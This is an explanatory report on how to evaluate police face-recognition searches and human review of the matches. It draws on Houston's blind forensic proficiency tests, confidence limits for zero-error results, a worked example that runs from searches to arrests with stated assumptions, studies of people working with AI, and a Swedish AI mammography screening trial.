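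The evaluation should give reviewers their usual screens, case details, time limits and number of searches per day. Volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues judged single pairs, so the results cannot predict what a tired officer will do with a list of 243 candidates.

The faces should be look-alikes that the agency's own software returns. Volunteers in that experiment had a sensitivity of 1.24 on the most convincing false matches. People score between 1.64 and 1.75 on a standard face-matching test, whose pairs researchers chose with the help of an older algorithm and human ratings. An agency that used the standard test would probably overestimate its reviewers' ability.

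Staff also have to record the outcome of every match, including leads that nobody pursued. If a detective drops a lead because the suspect has an alibi, the record should say so, since the software and the reviewer made an error that a later check caught. Evaluators should keep following cases for months after an arrest, because a mistake can take that long to surface, as it did for Angela Lipps.

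Evaluators should report errors separately for each demographic group, assigning each error to the group of the person wrongly matched. Small numbers will limit what these figures can show, so they should publish the counts along with the percentages.

### Hidden test cases in a Houston laboratory

Reviewers who know they are being tested may not work as they normally do, which also limits the fingerprint studies. In a 1977 study, American forensic laboratories received some samples labeled as tests and others disguised as ordinary work. They produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

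Hundl's team described how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, has been slipping disguised test cases into its daily work since 2015. For a fingerprint test, staff volunteers have their prints added to a local database under invented names. Quality staff then make a print on a smooth surface, lift it with tape and attach it to a police card with a false address and a sketch of the scene. The case gets a real police number, and the police property room handles it like any other evidence. Several officers let the laboratory use their names for tests that need a formal request. By 2018, the laboratory aimed for the tests to equal 5 percent of each section's monthly casework.

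Analysts spotted 51 of the 901 tests completed by the end of 2018. They receive a coffee shop gift card for spotting a test and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their nondominant hands. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar," although she had never examined it.

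The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but a result did not have to be correct to get that rating. An examiner still passed if the fingerprint search failed to list the person who had left the print. This is a fair way to judge the examiner, but it hides failures of the search.

Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) looked at those failures in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*. Over about two and a half years, the laboratory hid 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners made no false identifications, but when the right person was in the database, only 41.7 percent of searches put that person on the candidate list. When the search did list the right person, examiners missed the match only twice, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), a summary from a US research center on forensic statistics. Most of the missed matches therefore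 came from the search. An ordinary test, in which examiners are given two prints to compare, would not have revealed this.

The results are also reassuring about look-alikes. When the right person was missing from the candidate list, the examiners identified no one. But Hundl and colleagues explain that the laboratory used only property and nonviolent crimes for these tests, because prints from other crimes also go to state and federal databases, where the volunteers' real names are on file. The tests therefore left out the largest databases, where a print as close as Brandon Mayfield's is most likely to turn up.

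Hidden tests of firearms examiners similarly produced no false identifications but many inconclusive answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 143 comparisons of bullets or cartridge cases that had come from different guns. Examiners called 106 of them, or 74 percent, inconclusive. The laboratory accepts such answers when the marks are poor, and it had made many of the comparisons difficult on purpose. But the lack of errors alone does not show how seldom the examiners ruled out the wrong gun.

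Houston's firearms examiners also disagreed fairly often when the second examiner could not see the first one's conclusion. Hundl and colleagues report that 8 of 40 such checks led to a discussion because the two had reached different conclusions. In the FBI fingerprint unit that misidentified Mayfield, no disagreement had reached the unit's head for years, though that unit did different work.

By its tenth anniversary in September 2025, the program had reached 4,078 hidden cases, and creating the evidence for them had taken roughly 5,000 hours, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). Hundl and colleagues estimated that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for such a program. Materials for the fingerprint tests cost $20 in 2018, compared with about $6,000 for the declared tests the laboratory bought that year.

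A police force could test face searches in much the same way. Volunteers could act out a theft in front of a shop camera, some with their photos in the gallery under invented names and others with no photo there. If a reviewer picked someone when the volunteer's photo wasn't in the gallery, the lead would point to a real and innocent person, so the staff running the test would have to stop the lead before a detective acted on it. Hidden cases can test the search and the review, but the force needs records of real cases to learn what happens afterward.

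### What a test with no errors can show

When a test finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

with 95 percent confidence. Houston's 376 hidden prints without a false identification are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8 percent. If prints from the same case tend to produce the same mistakes, it is safer to count the 144 cases, which gives about 2.1 percent.

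The calculation must include only trials in which the error could have happened. Neuman and colleagues report 570 decisions, but an examiner could falsely identify a gun only in the 143 comparisons where the guns were different. Using only those comparisons raises the upper limit on the false identification rate from 0.5 percent to about 2.1 percent.

A laboratory needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show that its false identification rate is below 1 in 1,000. At Houston's 2018 target of ten fingerprint comparison tests a month, that would take 25 years. Laboratories could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, but the pooled rate might hide a bad laboratory.

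The same caution applies to small samples from the field. None of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in a year led to an arrest. Ten alerts are too few for the shortcut, but by the full formula, as many as 26 percent of such alerts could still lead to an arrest. Likewise, if a force arrests 30 people from one demographic group after face matches and finds no mistakes, the true share of mistaken arrests in that group could still be about 10 percent.

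*Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, presents the Houston program as a way to collect the statistics that courts need to judge forensic methods. Hidden tests can provide these statistics, but before a court accepts a false-match rate of zero, it should ask how many chances for a false match the tests included.

### From 1,000 searches to 189 arrests

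The experiments described earlier provide enough rates to follow an example from search to arrest. Suppose police make 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the gallery in half of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90 percent of those. A reviewer looks only at the top candidate from each search and passes 67 percent of the correct candidates and 21 percent of the wrong ones. A witness then picks 55 percent of the guilty suspects from a lineup and 20 percent of the innocent ones, and police arrest everyone a witness picks.

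| Step | Right person | Innocent person | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software ranks someone first | 450 | 550 | 55% |
| The reviewer passes the match | about 302 | about 116 | 28% |
| The witness picks the suspect | about 166 | about 23 | 12% |

Police arrest about 189 people, and 12 percent of them are innocent. Police fail to arrest 334 of the 500 culprits who were in the gallery. The software misses 50 of these, and the reviewers and witnesses miss the other 284.

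The next table changes one part of the example at a time. The last row adds an alibi check that nine in ten guilty suspects and one in a hundred innocent ones would fail.

| Change | People arrested | Innocent | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 23 | 12% |
| The software ranks 99.9% of the culprits in the gallery first | 205 | 21 | 10% |
| Only 20% of culprits are in the gallery | 101 | 34 | 34% |
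| The reviewer passes every candidate | 358 | 110 | 31% |
| Police make arrests without a lineup | 417 | 116 | 28% |
| Police also check where the suspect was | 149 | Fewer than 1 | 0.2% |

Nearly perfect software lowers the share of innocent people only from 12 to 10 percent, because most wrong candidates come from searches for people who are not in the gallery. Under invented rates, checking the suspect's whereabouts removes almost all the mistakes but also prevents about 17 of the correct arrests.

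The 12 percent is not an estimate for any real police force, because the first two rates are assumptions and the others come from two different experiments. Neither experiment tested working police reviewers or real witnesses.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer and the witness make unrelated mistakes, which is probably too optimistic, because the same close resemblance can fool both. In the extreme case, witnesses would pick only suspects whom the reviewer would also pass. The lineup alone would then remove everyone the review removes, and 31 percent of the people arrested would be innocent, as in the row where the reviewer passes everyone.

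Separate experiments on each step can't show how often different steps go wrong on the same cases. An evaluation that followed the same cases through every step would measure the final error rate directly, including the effect of any overlap.

### Why 15 known wrongful arrests give no error rate

When Dillon sued in June 2026, the ACLU of Florida described him as one of 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face match, but the Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026.

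Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of arrests after face matches, and only part of that number is public. The federation reports that New York City's police made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the technology. Dividing the 15 known cases by 2,878 gives about 0.5 percent, but this is not a meaningful error rate because the 15 cases come from the whole country and include only those that became public, while the 2,878 arrests come from one city. Including arrests from other cities would lower the rate, and including undiscovered mistakes would raise it. At the 12 percent rate from the worked example, about 350 of New York's arrests would have been mistakes. We cannot tell from the known cases whether 0.5 or 12 percent is closer to the truth.

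Some mistakes probably go undiscovered because few people can notice them. Lazzaro (2025) explains in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that most police departments do not have to report when they use face recognition, and that few keep records of it. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may appear in police statistics as a success.

The *Washington Post* tried to fill part of this gap in January 2025 by asking police for their records. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to confirm the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, according to Biometric Update.

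In the survey, 65 percent of the departments with usable records had made an arrest without independent evidence, but the share among all 75 departments could be anywhere from 20 to 89 percent. The survey counts departments, not arrests, so a department that did this once counts as much as one that does it every week. An arrest without independent evidence can still be of the right person. The survey is therefore strong evidence that police often skip confirmation, but it doesn't measure how often they arrest the wrong person.

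The newspaper also examined eight wrongful arrests. Lazzaro reports that police failed to check alibis in six, did not collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical features in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. These failures plausibly explain why police did not catch the mistakes before making the arrests. But without the same information about correct arrests, nobody can tell how much more common the failures were in wrongful ones.

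The investigation's records include only cases that reached an arrest, so they do not show how many wrong candidates the software returned or how many of those candidates the detectives rejected. The records therefore cannot support Biometric Update's conclusion that the police, not the software, usually get it wrong.

### What studies of other AI systems show

Researchers in other fields have compared people who use AI with people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures each difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

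People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer of a face match does.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people using AI judged bird pictures correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people alone and 73 percent for the AI alone. With the same design and fake hotel reviews, the figures were 69, 55 and 73 percent, respectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

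The same researchers later automated the analysis, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. Again, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the extracted data may contain errors, but the pattern is more credible because the earlier analysis found it in mostly different studies.

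These findings fit the face-matching experiments in which people using a good algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. They do not justify letting software decide whom to arrest, because the analyses measure performance on a task that the AI can complete alone. Software that compares faces cannot find out where a suspect was on the night of a crime.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task, which is a more useful finding for police. Face searches could divide the work this way, with software comparing faces and detectives looking for other kinds of evidence. But the finding is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

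### A trial that randomized the whole workflow

Researchers in breast cancer screening have gone further and tested a complete workflow on real patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk X-rays to one radiologist and high-risk X-rays to two, and gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

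*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2 percent without a significant rise in false positives. The trial could not show which part of the workflow produced the gain, but a hospital does not need to know that to decide whether to adopt the whole system.

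The trial also measured what happened to the women after their images were read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives figures for the first 80,033 participants. Doctors called back 2.2 percent of women in the AI group for more tests, compared with 2.0 percent in the standard group. The false positive rate was 1.5 percent in both. By these figures, only about 28 percent of women called back in the AI group had cancer. That is acceptable in screening because further tests come before any treatment.

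In later results, cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12 percent less common in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Screening may have missed some of these cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show that AI screening was no worse than standard screening.

Police cannot copy all the methods used to evaluate cancer screening. Doctors learn from further tests and later diagnoses which women had cancer, but many crimes remain unsolved, and a conviction does not always prove that police found the right person. Screening images are also much more uniform than surveillance pictures. Above all, a woman called back by mistake gets another kind of test, whereas a suspect matched by mistake may be put in a lineup that depends on the same resemblance and then spend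 a night in jail.

A police force could randomly assign searches to different kinds of review, for example by hiding the similarity scores in half of them, while requiring independent evidence before any arrest. It would be wrong to drop that requirement for some suspects just to create a comparison group. The trial would measure the share of reviewers' leads that later proved wrong, which was 28 percent in the worked example. If a new procedure halved that share, a trial with about 130 leads in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, provided that investigators established the truth about nearly all of the leads. A large force could collect that many leads, and it wouldn't have to wait for wrongful arrests to compare the procedures.
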